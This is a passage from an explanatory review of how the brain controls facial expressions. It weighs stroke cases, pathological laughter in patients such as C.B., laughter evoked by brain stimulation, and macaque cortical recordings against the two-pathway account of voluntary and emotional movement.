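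The explanations predict different effects of large strokes. If the motor cortex of the healthy hemisphere kept the forehead moving by itself, the extent of damage to the other hemisphere should make little difference. If the forehead depends largely on the inner areas of the damaged hemisphere, it should weaken when a stroke also damages those areas or their fibres. *Analysis of Upper Facial Weakness* found that upper facial weakness does occur after strokes. It was strongly associated with lower facial weakness, and the severity of the two tended to rise together. Among patients with a weak lower face, those whose upper face was also weak tended to have had more severe strokes overall. This fits the explanation involving the inner areas, because a large stroke is more likely to damage the fibres from those areas. But severe strokes make most symptoms worse, so the correlation only weakly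 supports any particular route.

The Aachen patient's case suggests that the healthy hemisphere matters too. *Analysis of Upper Facial Weakness* describes fibres from the front cingulate area as running through the front part of the internal capsule and then along the inner side of the crus cerebri, a bundle of fibres at the front of the midbrain. This bundle continues into the front of the pons, where the patient had his stroke. His lesion was large and extended to the midline, so it probably cut fibres from both the inner and outer areas of the right hemisphere. Yet Töpper and colleagues noted that the stroke had largely spared the upper part of his face. Unless the fibres from the right inner areas escaped the damage, commands from his left hemisphere must have helped keep the left side of his forehead working.

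According to *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, people have considerably more voluntary control over the lower face, while the upper face is more active during genuine emotion. This partly returns to Darwin's ranking of muscles by how well people can control them, and suggests that a hidden feeling should leak more readily from the brow than from the mouth. The ranking is compatible with the two-pathway account, since some muscles may be harder to control than others even if each receives both voluntary and emotional commands.

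### The route through relay cells

The amygdala can influence the face without going through the cortex. In Hopkins's *Amygdalotegmental projections in the rat, cat and rhesus monkey* (1975), tracer injected into the brainstem labelled many cells in the amygdala on the same side in all three species. These cells form a previously unreported pathway that runs down to the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem.

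Hopkins and Holstege traced the same fibres in cats. Many ended in the lateral tegmental field, a region towards the side and back of the brainstem, and others in centres that help regulate the internal organs. Hopkins and Holstege concluded that the pathway helps combine the movements and bodily changes of a cat defending itself.

Relay cells in the lateral tegmental field carry the signal on to the facial nucleus. Mogoseanu and Smith demonstrated this link in rats in *Monosynaptic innervation of facial motoneurones by neurones of the parvicellular reticular formation*, using two tracers. They injected one into the facial muscles, from which it travelled back to the motor neurons, and the other into the parvicellular reticular formation, a part of the brainstem that contains such relay cells. With an electron microscope, they found direct contacts between the two sets of cells.

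Sources disagree about whether the amygdala always reaches the facial nucleus through relay cells. Müri cites Hopkins and Holstege's experiments as evidence that the cat's amygdala sends fibres directly to the nucleus, and he cites a similar finding in rats. But the summary of Hopkins and Holstege's paper doesn't list the facial nucleus among the places where the fibres ended. Töpper and colleagues state that neither the amygdala nor the lateral hypothalamus connects directly to the nucleus. For macaques, Müri reports fibres from the amygdala to the relay cells but no direct ones to the nucleus. Macaques are more closely related to humans than cats or rats are, so the human amygdala probably depends on relay cells too.

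Sources also differ on how the hypothalamus connects to the facial nucleus. Müri writes that the nucleus receives very strong input from the lateral hypothalamus, whereas Töpper and colleagues describe that input as passing through relay cells. *Comparative neuroanatomy* allows for both direct and indirect routes but describes the indirect one as more common.

Holstege described relay connections to particular groups of facial motor neurons, including those for the ears and for a broad muscle of the neck. He introduced the idea of an "emotional motor system", which controls the movements and bodily changes that go with an emotion. In cats, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe sends fibres to the lateral tegmental field, giving it indirect access to the motor neurons of the mouth.

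The emotional system can also stop movement. *Comparative neuroanatomy* treats as central the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that receives fibres from the amygdala and acts on motor neurons through other cells. Much of what it does is suppress movement, as when a frightened rodent freezes. If it also suppresses movement in human faces, fear could show as unusual stillness, which an observer would find harder to identify than a frightened expression.

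### Where the routes meet

All the routes meet at the facial nucleus in the lower pons. They could also meet earlier if voluntary and emotional commands pass through the same relay cells.

The strokes in the front and the back of the pons indicate that the two sets of fibres are still at least partly separate there, not far above the facial nucleus. Müri concludes from such cases that the two systems are independent down to the nucleus. That is a stronger claim than Töpper and colleagues made about the upper pons, and stronger than the strokes can support, since damage in one place cannot rule out an exchange of signals above or below it.

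Nerve tracing in macaques gives a reason to doubt that the voluntary and emotional pathways are completely independent. According to *Changes of motor corticobulbar projections following different lesion types*, the motor areas of the cortex send fibres to both sides of the reticular formation, a network of cells in the core of the brainstem. The premotor cortex and the supplementary motor area send denser projections than the primary motor cortex. Fibres from voluntary areas can therefore reach the broad region that contains the relay cells. To show whether they end on the same relay cells as fibres from the amygdala, a tracing study would have to label both sets of fibres in one brain.

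The Aachen stroke also offers a clue to how the emotional command for a laugh travels. Müri suggests that the rear cingulate area, which helps to raise the upper lip, may allow stroke patients to smile with the side of the face that they cannot move on request. This explanation fits a stroke in the outer cortex, which leaves the inner surface intact. It fits a stroke in the pons less well if the fibres from the rear cingulate area run with those from the front one, because the Aachen stroke would probably have cut both. The patient's laugh would then have reached the left corner of his mouth by another route. Töpper and colleagues proposed a route from the amygdala and hypothalamus, whose fibres run to the back of the brainstem, which the stroke had spared.

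That proposal leaves out the thalamus, where strokes often cause emotional facial paresis. Müri infers another pathway from the frontal lobe through the thalamus to the pons. His evidence is the pattern of damage in patients, so this pathway is less well established than the routes anatomists have traced in animals.

### Origins, fibres and functions

People who write that the face has two pathways may mean that voluntary and emotional commands start in different places, that they travel along different fibres, or that some cells serve only voluntary movements and others only emotional ones.

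Tracing studies give good evidence that the nerve routes to the face have separate origins. Cells in several areas of the macaque cortex send fibres to the facial nucleus, and the amygdala reaches it through the brainstem. These are many more than two origins, and researchers arrive at two only by grouping the areas according to what they think each one does.

Tracing also shows separate fibres, though less completely. Fibres from the front cingulate area and the primary motor cortex end mostly in different parts of the facial nucleus, but fibres from the rear cingulate area end in the lateral group, which also receives fibres from the motor cortex. In humans, the evidence that the fibres lie apart comes from the strokes in the pons.

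Tracing cannot show that nerve routes have separate functions. Tracer in a dead monkey's brain can show that a cell in the cingulate cortex could affect the mouth, but not whether the cell was active when the monkey bared its teeth in fear, when it chewed its food, or both. Areas with separate fibres could still work together, and the inner and outer face areas are directly connected to each other. *Neural Synchrony Links Sensorimotor Cortices in a Network for Facial Motor Control* gives these connections as one reason for suspecting that the areas work as one network.

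The argument that emotion leaks because people cannot fully block it voluntarily also depends on what the nerve fibres do. The fibres from the premotor cortex and the supplementary motor area to the reticular formation could hold back a laugh before it reaches the motor neurons, or they could equally help produce a posed smile. Tracers show where a fibre ends, but not whether it excites or inhibits the cells it reaches.

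## Laughing and crying set off by disease or electrical stimulation

Neurologists have learned more about what starts and restrains laughter from patients who laugh without a good reason because disease has damaged their brain or a surgeon has electrically stimulated part of it.

### Outbursts that patients cannot stop

In March 1998 a 51-year-old landscaper had a stroke. He immediately began to have fits of crying, and soon had fits of laughter too. *Pathological laughter and crying* (Parvizi, Anderson and colleagues, 2001) describes the patient, C.B., as he was when first examined, about 14 months after the stroke. He cried at a joke and laughed when he failed a test. His laughter could turn into crying even though the trigger had not changed. If he had laughed recently, he was more likely to laugh at the next trigger, whatever it was, and he might burst out repeatedly for half an hour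 or more at things that were not funny. The attacks embarrassed him deeply and he struggled to stop them. He had little control over how an attack began, but he usually gained some within 30 seconds to two minutes.

Doctors call this condition pathological laughing and crying, or pseudobulbar affect. Xia's 60-year-old patient, who could not keep his eyes shut, had it at the start of his illness. In *Pathological Crying and Laughing in Motor Neuron Disease*, Finegan, Chipika and colleagues (2019) estimate that it affects between a quarter and a half of people with motor neuron disease, which destroys the nerve cells that control movement. The outbursts also occur after head injuries and strokes, and in multiple sclerosis.

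Researchers disagree about how much an outburst must differ from what the patient feels to count as pathological. The neurologist Klaus Poeck drew up strict criteria in 1969. According to *Pathological laughter as prodromal manifestation of transient ischemic attacks*, these require that the patient's feelings not change to match the outburst and that the patient have no control over its length or strength. C.B. would not quite qualify, because he regained some control and would eventually feel jolly or sad after a long attack. Later criteria also include outbursts that fit the patient's mood but are far too strong for it. Finegan and colleagues treat the condition as a spectrum, from occasional exaggerated outbursts to frequent ones that contradict the patient's mood. A patient in a published case of pseudobulbar affect may therefore have felt amused while laughing.

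### Release from voluntary control, or a misinformed cerebellum

Most neurologists until recently accepted the explanation of outbursts of laughing and crying caused by disease that the neurologist Wilson (1924) gave in *Some Problems in Neurology*. He supposed that a centre in the brainstem coordinates the face and breathing during laughter and crying, and that two pathways lead to it. One sets the centre off involuntarily, and the other runs from the motor areas of the cortex and gives people voluntary control. Wilson attributed the outbursts to damage to the voluntary paths or to "any state in which these exercise imperfect control".

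Wilson's explanation involves two pathways, one of which only partly restrains the other, and the argument for leakage depends on the same idea. His explanation would also show why emotional movements sometimes look exaggerated in volitional facial paresis. As evidence, he cited patients who could not move their faces on request but still smiled, laughed and cried. Later autopsies seemed to support him. Poeck reviewed 30 patients and found that all of them had damage to the internal capsule, through which the voluntary fibres descend.

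Parvizi and colleagues object that many patients with outbursts have normal voluntary control of the face and breathing, and can imitate a laugh on request. C.B. had normal strength, and people whose faces are paralysed on both sides are not especially prone to outbursts. Wilson himself had puzzled over some of this. These objections are serious if the outbursts come from losing the whole voluntary pathway. But the fibres that restrain a laugh need not be the ones that produce a posed grin, and a small stroke might cut only the restraining ones. Wilson's account has more difficulty explaining why the wrong expression appears, because losing restraint should make a person laugh too readily at jokes, whereas C.B. cried at one.

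Parvizi and colleagues propose a rival explanation centred on the cerebellum, a structure behind the brainstem that adjusts movements to circumstances. They think it adjusts emotional expressions too, so that a joke that makes someone roar with laughter among friends draws only a slight smile in a tense meeting. People learn these adjustments and then make them automatically. The cerebellum needs information about the situation, much of which comes from the cortex by way of the pons. C.B. had five small lesions, all along that route, and scans showed no damage elsewhere. On this view, his cerebellum was still adjusting his laughter and crying, but with only part of the information it needed.

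C.B. had five lesions, so his case cannot show which of them caused his crying. The route to the cerebellum also passes through the internal capsule, so Poeck's autopsies fit both explanations equally well. *Exaggerated Crying and Tremor With a Cerebellar Cyst* describes a man with pathological crying whose scans showed only a cyst pressing on the middle of the cerebellum. But cysts of this kind are present from birth, so the timing is much weaker evidence of cause than it is for C.B., whose crying began right after his stroke.

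A fairer test compares people with the same disease who do and do not have outbursts. Finegan and colleagues review a study by Floeter's group, who scanned 22 people with motor neuron disease who had outbursts and 25 who did not. Both groups had damage in the internal capsule. The people with outbursts had more abnormal fibres in the pons and on the way into the cerebellum, as Parvizi and colleagues would expect, and beneath the left motor cortex, as Wilson would expect. Another study in the review found outbursts in 39 percent of patients whose disease mainly affected the neurons that descend from the cortex, and in 10 percent of those whose disease mainly affected the neurons that run to the muscles. That fits either explanation, because both rely on fibres from the cortex. Finegan and colleagues conclude that damage to the corticobulbar tract is neither necessary nor sufficient for the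 outbursts, and that the outbursts come from disruption of a widespread network.

The two explanations imply different causes of leakage. If Wilson was right, people hold back laughter through the voluntary pathway, and a laugh escapes when that pathway is too weak. If Parvizi and colleagues are right, some of the restraint happens without any effort of will, and a smile can escape because the brain has misjudged the situation. Finegan and colleagues also cite a laboratory study in which 21 patients with outbursts were worse at regulating their facial expressions than 14 patients who had the same disease without outbursts. This links outbursts to poorer control of expression, but it doesn't show which kind of restraint had failed.

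Control over laughing and crying can also recover. C.B.'s doctors gave him citalopram, an antidepressant, although his tests showed no significant depression. On a 54-point scale of the outbursts' severity, his score fell from 20 to 2 in two weeks and to 0 in six. In that time the drug cannot have rebuilt the fibres the stroke destroyed, so the lesions must have made the outbursts possible but not inevitable.

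### Laughter from an electrode

Before surgery for severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brain to find where the seizures start. The patient is awake, so doctors can pass a small current between the electrode contacts, watch the face and ask what the patient feels. This lets them test whether activity in one place is enough to start a movement, whereas studying strokes shows which parts of the brain the movement needs.

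In *Contralateral smile and laughter, but no mirth, induced by electrical stimulation*, Sperli, Spinelli and colleagues (2006) stimulated the right cingulate gyrus of one patient. At low voltage, the patient smiled on the left side of the face. With stronger currents, the patient smiled on both sides and laughed, but felt no amusement. The one-sided smile fits Töpper and colleagues' view that emotional signals to the lower face mostly cross to the opposite side.

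Reports like this led some researchers to propose that the temporal lobe produces the amusement, while the anterior cingulate cortex and motor areas produce the movement. Caruana, Avanzini and colleagues (2015) had a much larger set of cases to test this with in *Mirth and laughter elicited by electrical stimulation of the human anterior cingulate*. When they stimulated the pregenual part of the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, ten patients laughed. Five burst out laughing with clear amusement, while the other five laughed without evident amusement. They concluded that the area takes part in both the movement and the feeling, and that no sharp line separates motor centres for laughter from emotional ones.

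These ten cases include only people who laughed, so they can't show how often stimulating this area produces laughter. Describing amusement as "not evident" is also weaker than reporting that a patient clearly denied it. Some of these patients may have felt slightly amused without mentioning it, so the two groups may differ less than they appear to. Even so, a single patient who laughs heartily and reports no amusement, like the one Sperli and colleagues studied, is enough to show that laughter can occur without amusement.

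Stimulating the frontal operculum can also produce laughter. Caruana, Avanzini and colleagues (2020), in *Mirroring other's laughter*, found nine sites where stimulation made patients laugh, three each in the pregenual cingulate cortex, the frontal operculum and the temporal pole (the front tip of the temporal lobe). They started from the view that these areas control the emotional, communicative and cognitive sides of laughter respectively. Vaca, Lüders and colleagues (2011), in *Mirth and laughter elicited during brain stimulation*, report that stimulating the opercular part of the left inferior frontal gyrus consistently made one patient both laugh and feel amused, so an area supposed to control the communicative side of laughter can also produce the feeling.

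According to *Anatomo-functional basis of emotional and motor resonance elicited by facial expressions*, stimulating the anterior cingulate cortex often produced mirthful laughter, while stimulating the front of the insula typically produced fear, anxiety or nausea.

Deep brain stimulation, in which doctors implant electrodes in the brain to treat an illness, sometimes makes patients laugh as a side effect. *A Neuroanatomy of Positive Affect Display* describes two such patients. One laughed without pleasure, and only while the electrodes on both sides of the brain were on. The other's laughter matched what the patient felt but was exaggerated. Both kinds of laughter also occur in pseudobulbar affect.

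Researchers at Emory University stimulated the cingulum bundle, a tract of fibres, in a patient with epilepsy. Healthcare in Europe's *Laughter may be best medicine for brain surgery* reports that she laughed immediately and then felt calm and happy. Two other patients responded in the same way. The current can travel along the fibres it excites, so it may have directly activated areas that produce happiness. But C.B., who had no electrodes, also felt jolly after laughing for a long time at nothing, which suggests that laughter can bring on the feeling it normally expresses.

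All these patients had brain disorders, and years of seizures may have changed how their brains are connected, so the results are better evidence of what a human brain can do than of which areas most people use when they laugh.

### One network for laughter or two

Gerbella, Pinardi and colleagues (2021), in *Two Neural Networks for Laughter*, used tractography to look for the fibres that connect the sites where electrodes had produced laughter. Tractography estimates the course of fibre bundles in living people from how water diffuses through the brain. One network joined the pregenual cingulate cortex, the temporal pole and the ventral striatum, a part of the basal ganglia involved in reward. It reached the brainstem through a tract that starts in the hypothalamus. The other network joined the frontal operculum to the primary motor cortex and descended through the internal capsule. The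 two met in the pre-supplementary motor area, just in front of the supplementary motor area.

Gerbella and colleagues think the first network produces emotional laughter and the second produces non-emotional and conversational laughter. This would explain why people with Foix-Chavany-Marie syndrome, whose operculum is usually damaged on both sides, can still laugh. But tractography does not show what a bundle does, so these labels rest largely on the stimulation studies. The patient whom Vaca and colleagues described is an exception. Conversational laughter also differs from posed laughter, because people laugh along with a friend's remark without deciding to and without finding it funny.

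Brain imaging gives more support to the single-network account. Wattendorf and colleagues compared people who laughed on purpose, people who laughed because they were tickled, and people who tried not to laugh while being tickled. According to the summary in *Individual Differences in Laughter Perception Reveal Roles for Mentalizing and Sensorimotor Systems*, extensive parts of the laughter network were similarly active in all three conditions. Much of this overlap is expected, because any laugh uses the same muscles and breathing. A few areas could still differ, and tickling may set off a laugh differently from a joke. The suppression result bears more directly on leakage, because much of the network was similarly active whether or not the laugh came out. A person who keeps a straight face may therefore be preparing a laugh the whole time.

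Stimulating the motor cortex, which is usually assigned to the voluntary pathway, can also set off laughter. *Ictal laughter induced by repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation in stroke patients* (2026) describes two patients who laughed when doctors applied magnetic pulses over the left motor cortex. The laughter stopped when the doctors moved the coil to the prefrontal area and resumed when they moved it back. However, the doctors suspected seizures, which can spread well beyond the tissue under the coil.

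### What an escaped laugh reveals

Suppose that someone tells C.B. bad news and he laughs, although he is trying hard not to. He feels embarrassed, not amused, and the laugh does not show his embarrassment. An observer who knew nothing of his stroke would probably mistake the laugh for leakage and conclude that he secretly found the news funny. The laugh is evidence that the pathway for laughing is active, but by itself it is not evidence that he is amused.

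In patients whose outbursts match their mood, an observer would be right about the kind of emotion and wrong about its strength.

Lesions like C.B.'s are very rare, and people's cingulate cortex isn't electrically stimulated in everyday life. When a healthy person fails to hold back a laugh, the likeliest reason is still that something amused them. But healthy people may also have a common way of smiling without feeling amused. Caruana and colleagues showed their patients laughing faces while recording from the nine sites where stimulation had produced laughter. The cingulate sites responded to films of people laughing but not to photographs, and the opercular and temporal sites responded to neither. If the cingulate response is ever strong enough to move the face, someone at a funeral could smile because another mourner was giggling, and the smile would reveal nothing about their own mood.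 This is a conjecture, because the recordings measured brain activity and not facial movement.

C.B. wanted to stop laughing and for up to two minutes could not. His case is some of the clearest evidence that emotional movements can escape the will, although it comes from a damaged brain. But it weakens the inference from an escaped movement to an emotion behind it. Researchers studying leakage therefore need other evidence of what the person felt, such as what had just happened or what the person says afterwards. They need to get the person's account early, because someone who has been laughing for several minutes may have become amused by then.

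## Recordings from the face areas of the monkey cortex

Strokes and electrical stimulation disturb the brain, so they give only indirect evidence about how an undamaged brain moves the face. Recording from the face areas while an animal makes expressions spontaneously gives better evidence. Winrich Freiwald's laboratory at Rockefeller University did this in macaques and reported the results in two papers. In *Facial gestures are enacted through a cortical hierarchy of dynamic and stable codes*, Ianni, Vázquez and colleagues (2026) studied what the cells in each area do. In *Neural Synchrony Links Sensorimotor Cortices in a Network for Facial Motor Control*, Yuriria Vázquez and colleagues studied how the areas influence one another. According to Rockefeller University, the papers use the same data, so they do not confirm each other independently.

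In The Transmitter's *Some facial expressions are less reflexive than previously thought*, Freiwald said earlier research had led the group to expect large differences between emotional gestures and chewing. They expected the inner surface of the frontal lobe to drive the emotional gestures, as the stroke cases suggest.

### Three gestures and four areas

The researchers scanned two male macaques, one long-tailed and one rhesus, with functional MRI, which tracks changes in the blood supply to active parts of the brain. One map showed activity while the monkeys made facial expressions, and another showed activity when they received drops of juice and moved their mouths. The researchers then targeted places active in both maps, which helped exclude areas that respond to the body movements that sometimes go with an expression.

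The researchers implanted six to eight small grids of electrodes in the right half of each monkey's brain, with 256 channels in one monkey and 192 in the other. The grids covered the primary motor cortex and the ventral premotor cortex on the outer surface, the front cingulate area on the inner surface, and the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives sensations from the face. They did not cover the other two face areas, the supplementary motor area and the rear cingulate area.

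The monkeys made three kinds of movement. In a threat, a macaque stares straight ahead with its jaw open and its teeth bared. In lip-smacking, a friendly signal, it puckers its lips rapidly and flattens its ears. The third was chewing, which served as the example of a voluntary movement. To prompt threats and lip-smacks, the researchers showed the monkeys live monkeys and people, films of other monkeys, and an animated monkey face that copied the movements of an experimenter in another room. They prompted chewing with pieces of fruit.

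### Cells in every area took part in every gesture

Ianni and colleagues found that all four areas contained some cells that were active in all three gestures (threats, lip-smacks and chewing) and others that preferred one, in similar proportions across areas. They found no division between emotional movement on the inner surface and voluntary movement on the outer surface. With such a division, most face cells in the cingulate area should have responded to threats and lip-smacks, and most of those in the motor cortex to chewing.

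The cells were not simply tied to particular muscles either. The three gestures share many muscles, but two cells that tended to fire together during one gesture did not necessarily do so during another.

Ianni and colleagues also tested whether they could tell from the cells' firing which gesture a monkey was making. In this kind of test, a computer program called a decoder learns from the firing of many cells during labeled gestures, then classifies gestures from recordings it was not trained on. If it does better than guessing, the firing contains information about the gesture. The researchers could identify the gesture from the activity in every area, both during the movement and well before it began.

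This early activity may be a plan for the movement, but the monkey's situation also differed between kinds of gesture. Vázquez and colleagues describe sessions divided into blocks of 7 to 10 minutes, and the monkeys chewed during blocks in which someone fed them. A decoder could therefore identify chewing in advance from activity related to the sight of fruit. Threats and lip-smacks both followed social scenes, but probably not the same ones. Ianni and colleagues conclude that a gesture arises from contextual and sensory information that the brain combines before the face moves. According to The Transmitter, the cells active beforehand may represent the animal's internal state instead of the movement.

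The areas did differ in how their activity changed over time. Researchers measure this by training a decoder on the firing at one moment and testing it on the firing at another. If it still works, the code is stable, meaning that the cells represent the gesture in the same way at both times. If it fails but a decoder trained on the second moment works, the cells still represent the gesture, but in a different way. The cingulate code was stable, and a decoder trained on activity before the movement also worked during it. The codes in the primary motor and somatosensory cortex changed quickly, as expected of areas that track the face from moment to moment, and activity there predicted the exact movements especially well. The premotor code was intermediate in stability.

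In Scientific American's *Do monkeys make faces on purpose?*, Vázquez says each area encodes information at "a distinct tempo". The article suggests the cingulate area may keep track of slowly changing circumstances, such as whether a dominant male is still threatening. The second paper found signals travelling in both directions between areas, whereas The Transmitter describes the information as flowing from the cingulate cortex to the motor and somatosensory cortex. A stable code in one area and a fast-changing code in another do not show which area drives the other.

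### Signals between the areas

Vázquez and colleagues looked for links between the areas in two ways. First, in one monkey, they passed small pulses of current through electrodes in one area at a time while the animal sat still, and measured the voltage in the others. Stimulating any of the four areas produced a response in the other three. Pulses in the cingulate area produced fairly small responses in the outer areas, while pulses in the primary motor cortex produced a strong response in the cingulate area. The researchers caution that this imbalance may be a by-product of how the current excites cells at the stimulated site. The result shows that signals can pass between the inner and outer areas, but because the pulses are artificial, it cannot show how much the areas influence each other when a monkey makes a threat.

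For that, they compared the rhythms in the different areas. The combined activity of many cells makes the voltage in each area rise and fall. When the rhythms in two areas keep a steady timing relative to each other, researchers take it as a sign that the areas are communicating. The table shows how this coupling changed from rest when the face moved. Here, beta rhythms have 13 to 40 cycles a second and slow rhythms have 5 to 12.

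| Pair of areas | Threat | Lip-smack | Chewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front cingulate and primary motor | Stronger beta | Stronger beta | Stronger slow rhythms, weaker beta |
| Front cingulate and ventral premotor | Weaker beta | Stronger beta | Stronger slow rhythms, weaker beta |
| Primary motor and ventral premotor | Stronger beta | Stronger beta | Stronger beta and slow rhythms |

Vázquez and colleagues conclude that the face areas form a single network whose connections change with the gesture. The inner and outer areas interacted during all three movements, which would not be expected if each controlled its own kind of movement by itself.

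Yet the table also shows a difference that a two-pathway account would predict. Coupling between the cingulate area and the outer areas was significantly weaker in chewing than in the emotional gestures, while coupling between the two outer areas was about as strong. A test of whether activity in one area helps to predict later activity in another also found less influence from the cingulate area on the outer areas during chewing than during threats. The cingulate area seems to take part in all three movements but to influence the outer areas more in the emotional ones.

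These results have two weaknesses. First, the researchers cut each movement into half-second pieces and compared 1,200 pieces of threat with 1,200 of lip-smacking, and almost 5,000 of threat with the same number of chewing. One long threat can supply several pieces, and all of them come from two monkeys, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from that many separate movements. Second, two areas can be synchronized because a third drives both. The thalamus, which connects with much of the cortex, is an obvious candidate, and Vázquez and colleagues leave the deeper structures to future work.

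In the preprint's abstract, the researchers reject independent streams for the control of facial movement in general. In the published version, they limit that conclusion to "the cortical level".

### The claim of complete independence

That limit matters for the claim in the 2022 review *Spontaneous Facial Expressions and Micro-expressions Coding* that the voluntary and emotional systems are entirely independent before the facial nucleus. The review suggests that this independence may be why people cannot produce true emotional expressions at will, and therefore recommends eliciting real emotions when studying expressions.

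The reviewers' only evidence for independence is a 2007 case report of a patient who lost voluntary but not emotional facial movement after an injury caused bleeding in the midbrain. A single case of one kind of loss is not a double dissociation, and like the strokes in the pons, it cannot rule out an exchange of signals higher in the brain. The reviewers are also inconsistent, since they write a few sentences later that the two systems interact.

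The monkey recordings contradict the claim that voluntary and emotional expressions start in separate parts of the cortex. The primary motor cortex, the main source of voluntary commands to the face, was active during threats and lip-smacks and exchanged signals with the cingulate area. If the same is true of people, separate origins in the cortex cannot explain any difference between a posed smile and a real one. The two smiles could still differ in the order and strength of the muscle contractions. Researchers who want to study real expressions still have good reason to elicit real emotions, whatever the anatomy.

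### Active areas and necessary areas

The recordings seem to conflict with the evidence from strokes. If the motor cortex takes part in emotional gestures, damage to it should impair a spontaneous laugh as well as a deliberate grin. Sebastian Korb, a psychologist at the University of Essex, raised this objection in The Transmitter. People with damage to the outer areas can still smile spontaneously, and he regards this as strong evidence that the areas have at least partly different functions.

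In the same article, the psychologist Michael Platt distinguishes what an area does from what information is available there. The somatosensory cortex, for example, contained the same mixture of cells as the motor areas, and the gesture could be identified from its activity before the face moved. But its main function is to receive sensations, and Vázquez and colleagues found that it received much more influence from the motor areas than it sent back. They suggest that the motor areas may be sending it signals about a movement that is planned or under way. Some of the motor cortex's activity during a threat could similarly reflect signals about a movement that other areas are commanding.

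An area can also contribute to a movement without being necessary for it. Suppose that any smile needs 50 units of drive. In a laugh, the inner areas supply 70 units and the outer areas 30. In a posed grin, the inner areas supply 20 and the outer areas 80. Damage to the outer areas leaves the laugh with 70 units, which is enough, and the grin with 20, which is not. Damage to the inner areas leaves the grin with 80 and the laugh with 30. Damage to this brain could therefore produce both kinds of patient, even though recordings would show every area active in both movements.

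Ianni and colleagues found that the areas were equally involved, but this does not rule out such a brain. They measured how the cells' activity related to each gesture, and an area can have as many cells active during a threat as during chewing but drive the muscles much more strongly during one of them.

With 70 units instead of 100, the patient in the example would still laugh, but the laugh might be weaker or slower than before the stroke. On a strict two-pathway account, damage to the outer areas should not affect the laugh. Doctors usually judge the spared movement by eye and call it normal. Electrodes on the cheek could show whether it is, but researchers would need many patients, because nobody will have measured their laughs before the stroke.

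The network account may even explain the typical patient better, because the loss of both voluntary and emotional movement is easier to understand if the outer areas also contribute to emotional movement.

To find out which areas a gesture needs, researchers could switch off one area at a time in a monkey, for instance with a drug that wears off, and see which gestures fail. Platt likewise says that manipulating these signals could clarify how far the areas differ.

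### Fibres below the cortex

The strokes in the pons pose less of a problem, because they damage fibres that have already left the cortex. However much the cortical areas interact, each can still send commands down its own fibres. The abstract of an earlier version of Ianni and colleagues' paper, *Facial gestures are enacted via a cortical hierarchy of dynamic and stable codes*, describes the areas as "projecting in parallel downstream". The recordings did not include the brainstem, so they do not weaken the case that the two sets of fibres are partly separate there.

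The recordings also leave out the route from the amygdala to the facial nucleus through relay cells, which bypasses the cortex. Ianni and colleagues conclude that gestures are not merely reflexes, since so much of the cortex is active before and during them. That is reasonable, but the amygdala could still supply part of the command for a threat gesture through this other route at the same time.

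### Chewing as a stand-in for a posed smile

The bedside test compares two movements that use the same muscles. The monkey studies instead compare threats and lip-smacks with chewing, because the monkeys were not asked to bare their teeth. Chewing depends mainly on the jaw muscles, which a different nerve controls. It is also largely automatic once it has begun, so a monkey may decide to eat a piece of fruit but probably doesn't decide on each bite.

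Chewing is therefore a weak test of what the cingulate area does in voluntary movement, since cingulate cells that are active during chewing might be inactive during a movement made on command. Motor cortex activity during threats and lip-smacks is stronger evidence against a strict division, because it does not depend on how voluntary chewing is.

This interpretation of the recordings depends on threats and lip-smacks being emotional, which some researchers doubt. Scientific American reports that the evolutionary psychologists Bridget Waller and Jamie Whitehouse, in a commentary on the study, ask whether macaques intend the faces they make and treat expressions as "tools for social influence". Vázquez and colleagues note that lip-smacking may be a forerunner of speech and may combine emotional and voluntary control. If monkeys threaten partly on purpose, the two-pathway account would itself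 predict activity in the motor cortex during threats, and that activity would be weaker evidence about how the brain controls emotional movement.

Freiwald takes the results to mean that the distinction between emotion and cognition is "likely artificial". The distinction may instead be sound, with none of the three gestures being purely emotional or purely cognitive. Training a monkey to bare its teeth at a signal, and recording with the same electrodes, would allow a fairer comparison with a threat.

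Alan Fridlund, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, accepts that macaques use their faces strategically but doubts that staged laboratory meetings capture how they communicate. The monkeys had their heads fixed and often watched films, so their threats may have been milder than those they make to a rival in the same cage. The difference in intensity matters for leakage because the strongest emotions should be the hardest to suppress.

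### From macaques to people

In *Oromotor functional networks in the marmoset monkey*, an imaging study, marmosets' spontaneous mouth movements activated the anterior cingulate cortex and part of the prefrontal cortex but did not clearly activate the ventral premotor cortex, whereas in macaques the ventral premotor cortex took part in every gesture. Some of this difference may come from the methods, since imaging is less sensitive than electrodes placed among the cells. Imaging also gave slightly different results from electrodes within macaques. In 2018, Shepherd and Freiwald found some specialization from the inner to the outer areas but no dissociation, which is a milder conclusion than equal involvement.

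Human studies are few and measure activity less directly. *Neuronal correlates of voluntary facial movements* summarizes one in which blood flow was higher in the left motor cortex and both supplementary motor areas when people smiled on purpose than when comics made them smile or laugh. The left motor cortex result fits the traditional division, but the supplementary motor area result fits less well because that area lies on the inner surface, with the supposedly emotional areas.

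*Structural neuroanatomy of human facial behaviors* found almost the reverse for that area. Its researchers counted people's facial movements in five trials designed to arouse emotion and compared the counts with the size of brain regions. The sizes of the supplementary motor area and the middle part of the cingulate cortex were associated with emotional expressions specific to particular trials. When the researchers added up all the smiling and frowning across all trials, people who moved their faces more had larger face areas in the motor cortex on both sides. The cingulate cortex showed no such link. The size of a region cannot show when its cells are active, but the result suggests that the motor cortex serves facial movement in general and the cingulate cortex is more concerned with emotion. This agrees with the monkey recordings about the motor cortex and with the traditional account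 about the cingulate.

Vázquez and colleagues also cite human recordings from 2019 in which the motor cortex was active both when people spoke and when they smiled, so its involvement in emotional expression is probably not limited to macaques. Whether the human cingulate cortex takes part as fully in voluntary movement is much less certain.

### What the two-pathway account can keep

Descriptions of the two-pathway account often include two ideas that have to be dropped. One is that the inner face areas produce only emotional movements and the outer areas only voluntary ones. The other is that an emotional command bypasses the voluntary areas of the cortex on its way to the face. Neither idea was ever needed to explain the stroke cases.

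The two-pathway account can still include the claims that damage in different places impairs voluntary and emotional movement differently, and that the fibres are partly separate in the brainstem. It can also include the claim that the cingulate area matters more for emotional movement, as long as the difference is one of degree. This version is hard to tell apart from a single-network account whose areas contribute unequally. The two accounts still differ on what happens after damage. If the areas depend on one another, losing one should disturb the others, and the movements that patients appear to keep should be slightly impaired.

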